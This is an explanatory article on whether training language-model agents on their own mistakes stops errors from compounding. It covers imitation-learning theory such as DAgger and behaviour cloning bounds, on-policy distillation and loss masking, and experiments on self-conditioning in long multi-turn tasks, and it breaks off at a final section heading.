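# Does training language models on their own mistakes stop errors from compounding?

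## What does it mean for an assistant's mistakes to compound?

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file viewer, a command line or a web browser. At each step the model reads the record of everything that has happened so far, writes a message or a tool call, and gets a reply. Both go into the record, along with any mistakes the model made. If an agent misreads an error message at step 3, its misreading is still in the record it reads at step 40.

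The worry that one mistake will lead to more is older than language models. It comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying demonstrations. A self-driving car that has learned only from good drivers has never seen how to get back from the edge of the road, so one small swerve can lead to a larger one. Researchers in that field remedied this by training the system on the situations its own mistakes produce, and people who build language-model agents have adapted this method in several ways. Whether it works for them depends partly on which of at least four things "compound" means.

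### A coding agent and the wrong file

*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) includes the transcript of a coding agent trying to fix a bug in yamllint, a program that checks configuration files. Yamllint should skip any file that matches an "ignore" setting, but it failed when the user wrote that setting as a list. The agent opened config.py, which contained the bug, early on but missed it, and moved on to linter.py and cli.py, reading them fifty lines at a time. Then it cycled between linter.py and config.py. It asked for lines 200 to 250 of linter.py, which has 236 lines, and got an error. A few turns later it asked for the same range in config.py, which has 238. After 29 turns it had not found the bug. A stronger model then continued from the same transcript, found the two places in config.py that accepted only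 text, and fixed them.

As a better running example, suppose a slightly less capable agent opens linter.py on its third turn, writes that the fault must be there, and edits the file. Everything it does afterwards builds on that edit.

A *turn* is one output of the model (reasoning, a message or a tool call) followed by a reply from the user or the environment. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of turns in one attempt, and the *history* is the part of it that the model reads before it acts. At the tenth turn, the history holds the task description and the nine earlier turns, including the bad edit. The model's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its next output given the history. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, write this as π(a | s), the probability of output a given history s. In older theory, s stands for the "state", such as the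 position of a car on the road. An agent's state includes its own words, so two agents can face identical code and still be in different states because one of them has written down a false diagnosis.

The *student* is the model in training, and the *teacher* (the "expert" in older papers) is the stronger model or person whose actions or probabilities it learns from. In the yamllint transcript, the student is a model with 32 billion parameters and the teacher is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given outputs, and SFT on teacher trajectories is behaviour cloning. If the teacher goes straight to config.py and sees the fault, its trajectories don't show what to do after opening the wrong file. These trajectories are *off-policy* data for the student because it did not produce the histories in them. Data are *on-policy* when the histories come from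 the model in training. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares off-policy learning to watching a chess grandmaster, who plays excellent moves in positions a novice will rarely reach.

### The simplest model of a long task

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever came before, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of getting through t steps is then p multiplied by itself t times, or p^t. To find the length that the agent completes half the time, set p^t = 0.5 and take logarithms:

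t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If each step succeeds independently with probability p = 0.99, the chance of completing a task without error falls to 50% at about 69 steps. At p = 0.999, it does so at about 693 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the general formula ln(s)/ln(p) for the number of steps an agent can complete with success rate s. When p is close to 1, the length at 50% success is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer, although the gain is only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the feasible task. With p = 0.99, an agent can complete about 22 steps if it must succeed 80% of the time, and one step if it must succeed 99% of the time.

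In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) describes the same model in terms of radioactive decay. In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

The model assumes that the agent has the same chance of getting each step right, regardless of what happened in earlier steps, and that it never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues credit both assumptions to a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and use them only for illustration. Under these assumptions, no mistake causes another. The agent is as likely to get the hundredth step right as the first, and long tasks fail more often only because they contain more steps. A success rate that falls steeply with task length is therefore not, by itself, evidence that mistakes cause more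 mistakes.

Real agents can do better or worse than p^t. An agent that opens the wrong file, closes it and looks elsewhere loses only a few turns, so it does better, while one that becomes less accurate as it goes does worse. Measurements of real agents are close to the model's predictions but don't match them. The research organisation METR estimates an agent's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. A constant failure rate implies that the horizon for 80% success should be about three times shorter than this, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that it is four to six times shorter. Ord dropped the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds.

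But such a curve cannot show that, as Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks in a test are easy (p = 0.999) and half are hard (p = 0.9). Average success is then 67% on tasks of 10 steps. One constant rate would predict 45% at 20 steps, but the true average is 55%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easy tasks, where success barely drops. The agents' risk seems to fall over time, although it never changes within any task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao finds no evidence of a declining risk in these runs, but does find signs of a rising one for some frontier models, under assumptions that the data cannot verify.

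### Four things people call compounding

The simplest way mistakes compound is by *accumulation*, which is the only way that p^t describes. The agent had some chance of opening the wrong file at each of many steps, and at one of them it did. The remedy is to make each step more reliable, or to catch individual errors before they make the task fail.

*Covariate shift* is a difference between the histories a model trained on and those it encounters when it acts on its own. A student trained to copy a teacher that always opens config.py has never seen a history containing a mistaken edit to linter.py. If the student makes that edit, it has little training in what to do next, and a poor guess takes the history even further from what it trained on. In theory, total error can grow with the square of the task's length in the worst case. Lauffer and colleagues note that an agent's history can drift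 in two ways, through the state of the code and through the agent's own text. At the level of single tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model writes one at a time), the same problem is called *exposure bias*. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to training on fixed sequences written by a teacher. The remedy is to train the student on its own histories, each paired with a good next action.

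*Self-conditioning*, a term from Sinha and colleagues, is a rise in a model's error rate caused by the presence of its own earlier errors in the history. They suggest that it comes from training to predict the likeliest continuation of a text: after a page of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation. This can happen even when the history is familiar from training. The public internet presumably contains many confused debugging attempts that never recover, and a model trained on them learns to continue them the same way. Self-conditioning should therefore be distinguished from covariate shift. More familiarity with error-filled histories should help against covariate shift, but that familiarity may be what causes self-conditioning. The remedy would be to remove the errors from the history before the model processes it, or to train the model to solve the task instead of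 continuing the text.

Finally, there is *damage to the environment*. The bad edit to linter.py stays on the disk, so it would affect even a new agent with no mistakes in its history. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older models on synthetic tasks, three of which gave the model a stream of instructions. Of those three, success fell fastest for every model on the one that required a sequence of edits to a short string. Mittal's explanation is that one misapplied edit spoils every later step, however well the model reasons afterwards. That is plausible, but string edits may also be harder for a language model than the other two tasks, which involved account balances and the value of a variable. The remedy is to detect the damage and undo it, for instance with tests and saved versions.

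Errors carried over from earlier turns can easily be mistaken for a rising error rate. In Sinha and colleagues' main experiment, a model keeps a running total of numbers it looks up in a list. They avoid the confusion by scoring the change in the total at each turn. If the model adds wrongly at turn 5 and correctly at turn 6, the total is wrong at both turns, but they count turn 6 as correct. If they scored the total itself, they would record an error at every turn from turn 5 on, even though the model had made only one mistake.

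### The same mistake as context and as target

Five families of training methods expose a model to mistakes. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) lets the student model act, asks a teacher what it would have done at each history the student reached, and trains the student on those answers. Scheduled sampling trains a sequence model on text in which its own samples replace some of the correct preceding tokens. On-policy distillation has the student generate text and uses the teacher's probabilities to score each token. Recovery-trajectory training is supervised fine-tuning on trajectories that contain a mistake followed by its correction. Multi-turn reinforcement learning (multi-turn RL) trains on the model's own many-turn trajectories, weighted by a reward that often comes only at the end.

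Li and colleagues fit several of these into one formula. Each method maximises the average of w · log π(a | s), which raises the probability of output a after history s when the weight w is positive and lowers it when w is negative. The methods differ in where s, a and w come from.

| Method | History s | Output a | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher trajectories | teacher | teacher | 1 |
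| DAgger | mixture of teacher and student, moving towards the student | teacher | 1 |
| On-policy distillation | student | student | positive where the teacher rates the output likelier than the student does, negative where less likely |
| Reinforcement learning | student | student | how much better or worse than expected the output turned out |

A mistake in s is *context*, so the model learns what to do once linter.py already contains a bad edit. If the mistake is in a, it is a *target*, and a weight of 1 trains the model to make the bad edit. DAgger uses the student's mistakes only as context. Ordinary SFT on trajectories that contain the student's mistakes uses them as both context and targets. Reinforcement learning does too, but its weight can be negative, which makes the mistake less likely. If the only reward comes at the end and the attempt succeeds despite the mistake, the weight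 can be positive, which makes the mistake more likely.

*Loss masking* separates the two uses by keeping the bad turn in the history but setting its weight in the loss to zero. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 10,000 trajectories of coding agents, half of them failures, using a second model to mark the harmful steps in the failed ones. They evaluated the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with tests. Training on every step solved 28.5% of the issues. Dropping the failed trajectories raised this to 30.9%, and keeping them with the harmful steps masked raised it to 32.2%. The 28.5% and 32.2% runs used the same histories, so the 3.7-point gap is due only to the difference in targets. However, the second model caught only 28% of the harmful steps in a hand-labelled sample. Masking harmful steps in the successful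 trajectories as well lowered the score to 29.4%, which is evidence against the idea that imitating fewer errors is always better. *SWE-Lego* (2026) reports a gain of over 2 points from a simpler rule that masks responses that trigger an error message.

The mistakes in those trajectories were the teacher's. Lauffer and colleagues report corresponding results for a student's own turns. They let the student begin each task, had the teacher take over partway through, and kept the trajectories that passed the tests. Training their 32-billion-parameter student only on the teacher's turns, with its own turns as context, raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 31.2% to 40.0%. Training it on its own turns as well raised the score only to 31.8%. A 7-billion-parameter student, on a different set of issues, scored 17% with either method. Training only on the teacher's turns excluded the student's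 sound turns as well as its mistakes, so the comparison doesn't show that the mistakes alone caused the difference in scores at 32 billion parameters.

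## When does imitation theory predict that errors compound?

The quadratic worst case for covariate shift comes from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010). Later work kept the result but narrowed the conditions under which it matters.

### Where the square comes from

Suppose a task has T steps, each scored from 0 (useful) to 1 (wasted). Let ε be the share of steps at which the student's choice differs from the teacher's, measured on histories that the teacher produced. If the student erred at the same rate on its own histories, ε = 0.01 would mean about one bad step in a task of 100.

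But ε describes the student only while it stays on the teacher's path. Until its first mistake, the student has the same history as the teacher, so the chance that it leaves the path somewhere in T steps is at most Tε. After that, the test puts no limit on what it does, and it may waste every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying the two gives an extra cost of at most T²ε:

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

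Here J is the expected total cost of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) restate the result in this form in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Since the total cost cannot exceed T, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, T²ε is 100, so the bound allows every step to go wrong. In a more typical bad case, the student errs with probability 0.01 at each step, independently, and its first mistake ruins that step and all later ones. The chance that step t is still sound is 0.99^t, so on average about 37 of the 100 steps are ruined. If the student instead repairs each mistake within two steps, it makes about one mistake per task and loses about two steps. Its accuracy on the teacher's histories is the same in both cases.

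The quadratic growth is clearer when errors are rarer. At ε = 0.001 with no repair, the expected cost is 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples it. With two-step repair, the expected cost only doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4.

The cost can reach the full T²ε if the errors fall at the start. Suppose a student goes wrong with probability Tε on the first step and never again on the teacher's path. Its average error is still ε, but each mistake makes it fail the whole task. Ross and colleagues also cite an older example that is closer to a language model. A system learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, then has to use its own previous prediction instead. At ε = 0.01, the formula they quote gives about 29 mistakes in 100 items, compared with one if the system always received the correct previous item.

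The T²ε bound assumes that penalties add up over steps. A coding agent's work often gets a single pass or fail at the end, so the penalty for a mistake is at most 1, however early it comes. The same argument then gives a bound of Tε. At worst, any departure from the teacher's path fails the task, as in the p^t model. The quadratic bound therefore applies to wasted steps or to rewards earned along the way, but not to the pass rates that most agent benchmarks report.

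### How DAgger works

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) illustrates the problem with a simple model that learned to drive in a racing game from a person's steering and failed three or four times a lap. The model had not overfitted, since its error on unseen images was close to its training error, and no amount of extra driving data from the person stopped the failures.

For short tasks there is an easy remedy, which is to train a separate policy for each step. The first policy learns from the teacher as usual. It then drives for one step and hands over the wheel, and the second policy learns from what the teacher does next. Each policy trains on the histories that it will actually meet. This is impractical for tasks with hundreds of steps, so DAgger does something similar with one policy, in rounds:

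1. Collect teacher trajectories and train a first student on them.
2. Let the student attempt the task. In round i, the teacher may take each step with probability β_i, and the student takes the rest.
3. At every history reached, ask the teacher what it would do. Record the answer without acting on it.
4. Add these answers to the data from all earlier rounds.
5. Train a new student on everything and return to step 2. At the end, keep whichever student does best on validation tasks.

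The policy that acts in step 2 is a mixture, π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i, where π* is the teacher and π̂_i the current student. The teacher is mixed in because early students make mistakes that lead to histories later students will never reach, and labels for those histories are wasted. The average of β_i has to shrink to zero over the rounds. Ross and colleagues found that dropping the mixing after the first round often worked best.

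Suppose the student in the yamllint task has just made its bad edit to linter.py. In DAgger, the teacher sees that history and gives the action it would take next, which might be to undo the edit and open config.py. The student will train on that action later, but it chooses its own next action in the current attempt, so the next history the teacher sees may contain two bad edits. In the racing game, DAgger brought failures per lap close to zero with the same number of teacher examples.

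The guarantee depends on measuring ε in a different place, on the histories that the student itself produces. The proof compares attempts that differ only in when the teacher takes over. In one, the student takes the first t steps and the teacher finishes. In the other, the teacher takes over one step earlier. If student and teacher would choose the same action at step t, the two attempts cost the same. If not, the cost rises by at most u, the *recoverability constant*: the most that one wrong step can add to the total when the teacher does everything afterwards. Moving the handover from the start of the task to the end takes T such comparisons, and adding them up gives

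J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε

If the teacher can always repair a mistake in two steps, u is 2 and the bound for the running example is 2. If a mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) constructs a small problem of each kind. Cloning's total error can be on the order of T²ε even when one correct step would undo any mistake, because the student never saw that step. When recovery takes k steps, DAgger's total error is on the order of kTε. When recovery is impossible, any method's total error can be on the order of T²ε.

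The student may not be able to reach a low ε on its own histories, because each retraining changes those histories. The DAgger proof handles this with an idea from online learning. In each round, the learner chooses a policy before seeing the histories that policy produces and the teacher's answers to them. The learner's *regret* is the gap between its average error over all rounds and the average error of the single policy that would have done best across all of them. A *no-regret* method is one whose regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Retraining on all the data so far has this property for some kinds of loss. Once the mixing has faded, each policy is tested on its own histories, so its error in that round is its error when it acts alone. If the average of these errors approaches that of the best single policy, at least one policy in the sequence must do about as well.

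Ross and colleagues prove that about uT rounds are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming unlimited trajectories in each round. The ε in the guarantee is the error of that best single policy, and it may be large. Bagnell says that either the learning problem becomes too hard, or some student in the sequence makes only about Tε mistakes. The formal results also cover only fairly simple learners, such as linear predictors. Bagnell reports that DAgger also works well with more complex learners, but the proof does not cover language models.

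### When some mistakes cost more than others

DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher equally. If the yamllint agent opens a file it doesn't need, that counts as much as deleting the repository. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a car near a cliff. Once the car is over the edge, the teacher's advice is always to go straight, which is very easy to imitate. A student that drives off the cliff early can therefore agree with its teacher almost all the time.

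Their alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), records what an action leads to instead of which action the teacher prefers. It runs the student up to a random step, tries some action there, and lets the teacher finish the task. The cost from that step to the end is the teacher's *cost-to-go* for the action. The student then trains to pick actions with a low cost-to-go, and the data accumulate over rounds as in DAgger. As the number of rounds grows, the extra cost falls to at most T times the average gap between the cost-to-go of the best available policy's choices and the lowest possible cost-to-go. The bound doesn't include the constant u because that average already accounts for the damage done by each wrong step.

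Collecting this information takes a lot of teacher effort, because the teacher has to finish a whole task to produce one data point, whereas DAgger gets an answer at every step of an attempt. The cost-to-go can also mislead a student that is much weaker than its teacher. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short road along a cliff and a longer, safe one. The teacher can drive the short road, so its cost-to-go is lower there, and the student learns to take it and falls off. A coding agent could fail in the same way if it learned from a strong model that rewriting a module is the quickest fix, then started a rewrite it could not complete.

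### When ordinary fine-tuning avoids the penalty

The T²ε bound takes ε as given and leaves open how many demonstrations it takes to get there. Foster, Block and Misra answered that question in 2024, and the answer was much kinder to cloning. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate their result. The student has n complete teacher trajectories, drawn independently. It chooses from a finite set Π of policies, and the teacher's own policy is in that set, a condition called *realizability*. It trains with log loss, which means that it maximises the sum of the log probabilities of the teacher's actions, as supervised fine-tuning does. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

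D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

The Hellinger distance D measures how far the student's distribution over whole trajectories is from the teacher's. If each trajectory gets a score between 0 and 1, the student's average score is at most D below the teacher's, a bound that does not include the length T.

The reason is that the log probabilities of the steps add up to the log probability of the trajectory, so a student trained this way fits whole trajectories even though the loss looks like a sum over single steps. The result is consistent with the older one. A longer trajectory contains more examples, so for the same n the error per step falls as T rises, to roughly log|Π|/(nT) when the teacher is deterministic. Substituting this for ε turns T²ε into T·log|Π|/n, which is linear in T, and for a task marked pass or fail the remaining factor of T also disappears. This requires using the same policy at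 every step, as a language model does. With a separate policy for each step, log|Π| would itself grow with T.

Under these assumptions, DAgger has no advantage in the worst case, but it can have one on particular problems or when the teacher's help is counted differently. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts the teacher's answers to single histories instead of whole trajectories, and proves that an interactive student can need fewer answers than cloning does when mistakes are easy to recover from. Counting this way makes sense if the teacher is a person or a model billed per answer.

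Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested the prediction on language models. To ensure that the student could represent the teacher, they trained a small model with reinforcement learning and then had the original model imitate the result. On an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers matched the teacher, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. When they instead fine-tuned the student on a much larger model's answers to grade-school mathematics problems, it fell well short of that model. These tasks involve a single answer, with no tools or replies from an environment, so they don't settle the question for agents. But a written solution is a long sequence of tokens, and if exposure bias were a large effect in itself, some of it should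 have appeared there.

### When the student cannot copy the teacher

Most uses of distillation break the realizability assumption, since the goal is usually to make a small model behave like a large one. Rohatgi and colleagues show that length matters again under this *misspecification*. Even if some policy in Π is at a squared distance of only ε² from the teacher, log-loss training can return one whose squared distance is on the order of Tε². A different estimator would keep the loss within a constant factor of the best policy's at any length, but it is impractical to compute. Any method that adds up a loss over tokens or steps, including online imitation methods such as DAgger, can do worse than the best policy by a factor that grows at least in proportion to T.

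Experiments also suggest that misspecification is the more important cause. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied tasks in which the student cannot observe everything that matters, so it cannot copy its teacher exactly. It reports that the error of cloning rose strongly with length, even after dividing by the length and by the error in predicting actions, and that DAgger's error rose less. Earlier experiments on similar tasks, with students that could represent the teacher, found that error depended little on length.

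DAgger could do better in practice even though its worst case is no better, partly because distance from the teacher is a harsh standard. A student that opens files in a different order, or words its messages differently, is far from the teacher in Hellinger distance but may solve just as many tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore analyse the reward directly, for single-step tasks, where errors cannot compound, and find that online imitation still has an advantage. Suppose a strong teacher nearly always solves a problem by a method the student cannot follow, and only rarely by a plodding one that it could. A fixed set of the teacher's solutions will contain few of the plodding kind. If the student writes its own attempts and the teacher scores them, plodding solutions come up often and the student learns which of them are good. The guarantee requires the teacher's scores to agree with the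 true reward, or to differ from it only in ways the student cannot exploit.

In the experiments on agents, on-policy training can beat supervised fine-tuning for reasons unrelated to compounding, so a gain alone is weak evidence that errors were compounding. A gain that increases with the length of the task would be better evidence.

In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) find that training on the student's own trajectories can also let the student use a simpler model. Their algorithm, OVI, collects the teacher's actions along those trajectories and uses them to learn a policy that earns as much reward as the teacher's. The student's model only has to be able to represent the teacher's value function, which gives the expected reward after each action. This function can be far simpler than the teacher's policy, for instance if the teacher chooses arbitrarily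 between equally good options. They also prove that, with such a model, no method can in general match the teacher from a fixed set of teacher trajectories. In simulated control tasks, OVI outperformed both cloning and DAgger, most of all when the student's network was much narrower than the teacher's.

A teacher's mistakes are another reason to use interaction, even when the student could copy the teacher. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models a teacher that follows a good policy but deviates from it with probability η at each step. The student aims to match the good policy. If it learns from fixed trajectories, the number of demonstrations it needs grows exponentially with T, roughly as (1 − η)^−T, because error-free demonstrations become rare. With η = 0.05 and T = 100, only about one demonstration in 170 has no errors. With interaction, the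 number of rounds grows only with the square of T, provided that the student knows how the noise arises. The paper's experimental results are consistent with this theory, but the experiments use heavy noise. In one, the teacher errs on 20% of steps. In the other, it writes mathematics solutions at a sampling temperature of 4, which is far above normal use.

Sriraman and colleagues offer this partly to explain why on-policy distillation often beats fine-tuning in practice, even when teacher and student have the same architecture. Zhang and colleagues found no such gap in their experiments. Noisier teachers might account for the difference, but neither set of experiments tests that directly.

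### Where DAgger should help

DAgger's advantage over behavior cloning depends first on whether mistakes can be repaired. A coding agent can repair many of its mistakes, because version control can undo a bad edit in one command. An email sent to the wrong customer or a database deleted without a backup is hard or impossible to undo, so the agent needs to learn to avoid such mistakes. AggreVaTe's estimates of how much harm each action leads to are more useful for this than DAgger's labels of the correct action.

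The teacher also has to give a good answer from a history full of the student's mistakes. The original proof assumes that it can, since it treats the teacher as a policy that can be consulted anywhere and defines u by what happens when the teacher takes over. A language model acting as teacher may fail at this. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which proves a bound for web agents that learn from a single round of written corrections, lists failures that the classical theory does not account for, such as a correction that identifies the wrong step as the mistake, or a fluent one that refers to a page the agent never saw.

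Finally, the student should be unable to copy the teacher perfectly, since otherwise training on enough teacher trajectories would be sufficient. This is true of most small models learning from large ones, including those for which Li and colleagues and others have adapted DAgger. But the gap must not be so wide that the student cannot learn the teacher's answers. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) applied DAgger to two animal-tracking tasks on which cloning had scored 0%, and the score stayed at 0%. The paper attributes this to the tasks being too hard for the model, rather than to distribution shift. The experiment used only 50 corrected attempts per task and one round of retraining, so it can't rule out that more correction would have helped. Still, a student that almost never completes a task on its own mostly produces histories that offer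 little to learn from.

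## Do language models err more after their own errors?

Imitation theory limits how many errors a student can make after leaving the teacher's path, but it doesn't show whether language models become less accurate after their own mistakes. This is hard to measure because a model that has made many mistakes has usually built up a long history, and a long history can lower accuracy even if everything in it is correct.

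### Planting errors in the history

Sinha and colleagues separated the two effects with their running-total task. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the user names one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the total so far and replies with only the new total. The model needs no plan, because the user picks the words, and no outside knowledge, because the dictionary is in the prompt.

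Seven open models each did the task 100 times: Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion. All but the two smallest got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would do equally badly, but these models became less accurate as the turns went by. The decline appeared when they had to keep track of a total as well as look up and add numbers. When they only had to look up numbers, or only had to add pairs of them, they stayed almost perfect over long runs.

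To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, in the same format, and chose what share were wrong. They then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. When all the planted answers are correct, any drop since turn 1 must come from the length of the history. Raising the share of wrong answers doesn't change the length, so any further drop must come from the errors.

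Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even after an error-free history, and it fell further as the share of planted errors in the history rose. Larger model size helped only with the drop after an error-free history. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 in that case, but they still got worse as the planted errors increased.

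This is good evidence that errors in the history cause more errors, at least in models that answer without reasoning first. It is weaker evidence about how much this matters in practice, because a history with half its totals wrong is much worse than most models would produce on an easy task. The scoring would also count a model as wrong if it noticed the planted errors and went back to the true total, because the score depends on the change since the previous answer. That probably explains little of the effect. Without written reasoning, even the largest of these models could not add more than about six numbers in one reply, so they had little chance of recomputing a total from a hundred numbers.

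### The exception: models that think first

Qwen3 models also have a "thinking" mode, in which they write out their reasoning before each answer. In this mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same regardless of the share of planted errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that these models learned to think through reinforcement learning, which rewards success at the task and so may have weakened their tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The second is that the chat software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each new turn independently. Every thinking run had both features, so we can't tell from this experiment which one mattered.

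Separating them is hard. Sinha and colleagues prompted models without this training to reason step by step and deleted their old reasoning in the same way, but the models imitated the bare answers in their history and stopped reasoning. When the researchers instead kept the reasoning and used a program to plant errors in it, Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned, so writing out some reasoning is not enough by itself to prevent this. But the planted errors may not match natural ones, which can occur in the lookup, the addition or both, in a mixture that is hard to imitate.

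The task also makes it unusually easy to ignore earlier turns. At each turn the model needs only the latest total and one new number, and the thinking models did not revisit their earlier answers in their reasoning. A coding agent at turn 40 depends more on its history, because it needs to know which files it has read, what the test results were and what it has already changed. If thinking helps mainly because the model stops looking at earlier turns, it may help less for an agent that has to look at them.

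Thinking models can also carry out very long calculations within a single reply. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and searched for the largest number of words they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432. If each addition failed independently, GPT-5's result would mean about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. A model reads its own reasoning as it writes it, so an early error could in principle cause more. Either GPT-5 made extremely few errors or it caught most of them, and we can't tell which from the final accuracy.

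### When the wrong answer is to the same question

Reasoning models can still do worse after a mistake. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested models on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. It gave the models a failed draft and looked only at runs in which they correctly judged the draft to be wrong. OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than it did with no draft. Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered, and some even scored higher than they did without a draft. Models may spot the error more often in their better runs, which could inflate the Nemotron scores. The GPT-OSS-20B result is harder to explain away, because the model did worse even when it recognised the mistake.

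Wrong answers hurt in the Game of 24 but didn't hurt Qwen3 in the running-total task. One likely reason is that each turn of the running-total task asks a new question, while the old totals answer earlier ones. In the Game of 24, the draft is an attempt at the same problem the model is trying to solve, so the model can borrow from it. An agent that has written "the fault must be in linter.py" is in a similar position, because it is still looking for the fault and its history contains a wrong answer to that question.

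Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, found the same problem in stronger models. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (with thinking enabled, up to 2,048 tokens) on problems where the conversation already contained a wrong answer, either as the model's own earlier reply or as a suggestion from the user. Performance fell by 38% on spatial mathematics and by 40% on coding, and the models tended to repeat the wrong answer. The wrong answers didn't have to be plausible. On mathematics problems that a model always solved, the planted answer was a random whole number up to 100. In small open models, performance dropped by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

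The size of these drops depends partly on the choice of problems. The model was tested on 43 mathematics problems and 50 coding problems, and it had failed all the coding problems on its first try. A wrong answer in the history may do less damage on problems that a model finds easy. The model also got unusually little feedback. The user repeated the question without any sign that the last answer was wrong, whereas a coding agent often gets an error message or a failed test.

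In an earlier experiment, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by Laban and colleagues (2025), the user revealed a task piece by piece. As Nam and colleagues summarise it, models often answered before they had all the information, then failed to recover even when the last message supplied everything they needed. Either the wrong answers or the scattered instructions could have caused this failure. Nam and colleagues gave the whole problem from the start, so their results suggest that wrong answers do harm even when the instructions aren't scattered.

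A model's earlier answer, right or wrong, can also influence its answer to a different question. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) puts a "Yes" or "No" in the model's own previous turn, in reply to a question such as whether chess is a game, and measures how this shifts the odds of its answer to another question. The mechanism seems to vary between models. In three base models, which had learned only to predict text, pushing the model's internal activity a fixed distance along one direction moved the second answer the opposite way on at most 21% of questions. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which was further trained to follow instructions, it did so on 96%. A finding about self-conditioning in one model may therefore not hold for another.

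However, a model often reaches the right answer despite a single error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers, altered one step, cut off everything after it and had the model continue. The error led to a wrong final answer in 27.8% of cases. In 26.9% the model openly corrected the error, and in the other 45.3% it reached the right answer without mentioning it. A simpler set of grading rules had put the share of wrong answers at 43.0%. With either grading method, most of the altered chains still ended in the right answer, whereas the p^t model assumes that any error makes the final answer wrong.

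### Repeated mistakes in agent tasks

Tool-using agents are the most important case here, but there is less evidence about them. Sinha and colleagues examined failed attempts that Zhu and colleagues (2025) had annotated with the reason for each failure. The attempts came from GAIA (questions that require web searches and other tools), ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation) and WebShop (purchases in a simulated online shop). Sinha and colleagues looked for annotations that described an agent repeating earlier mistakes until the attempt failed. In one, a WebShop agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. They estimate that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop resemble self-conditioning.

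"Resemble" is the right word because, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, whether a given step was correct is a matter of judgement in these tasks. Repetition also has other causes. An agent that doesn't know how to find the right product will probably fail at its fifth search for the same reason it failed at its first, even if someone erases the first four. The percentages are also shares of failures, so they don't measure how likely an agent is to make another mistake after making one.

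### Does the failure rate rise over a long task?

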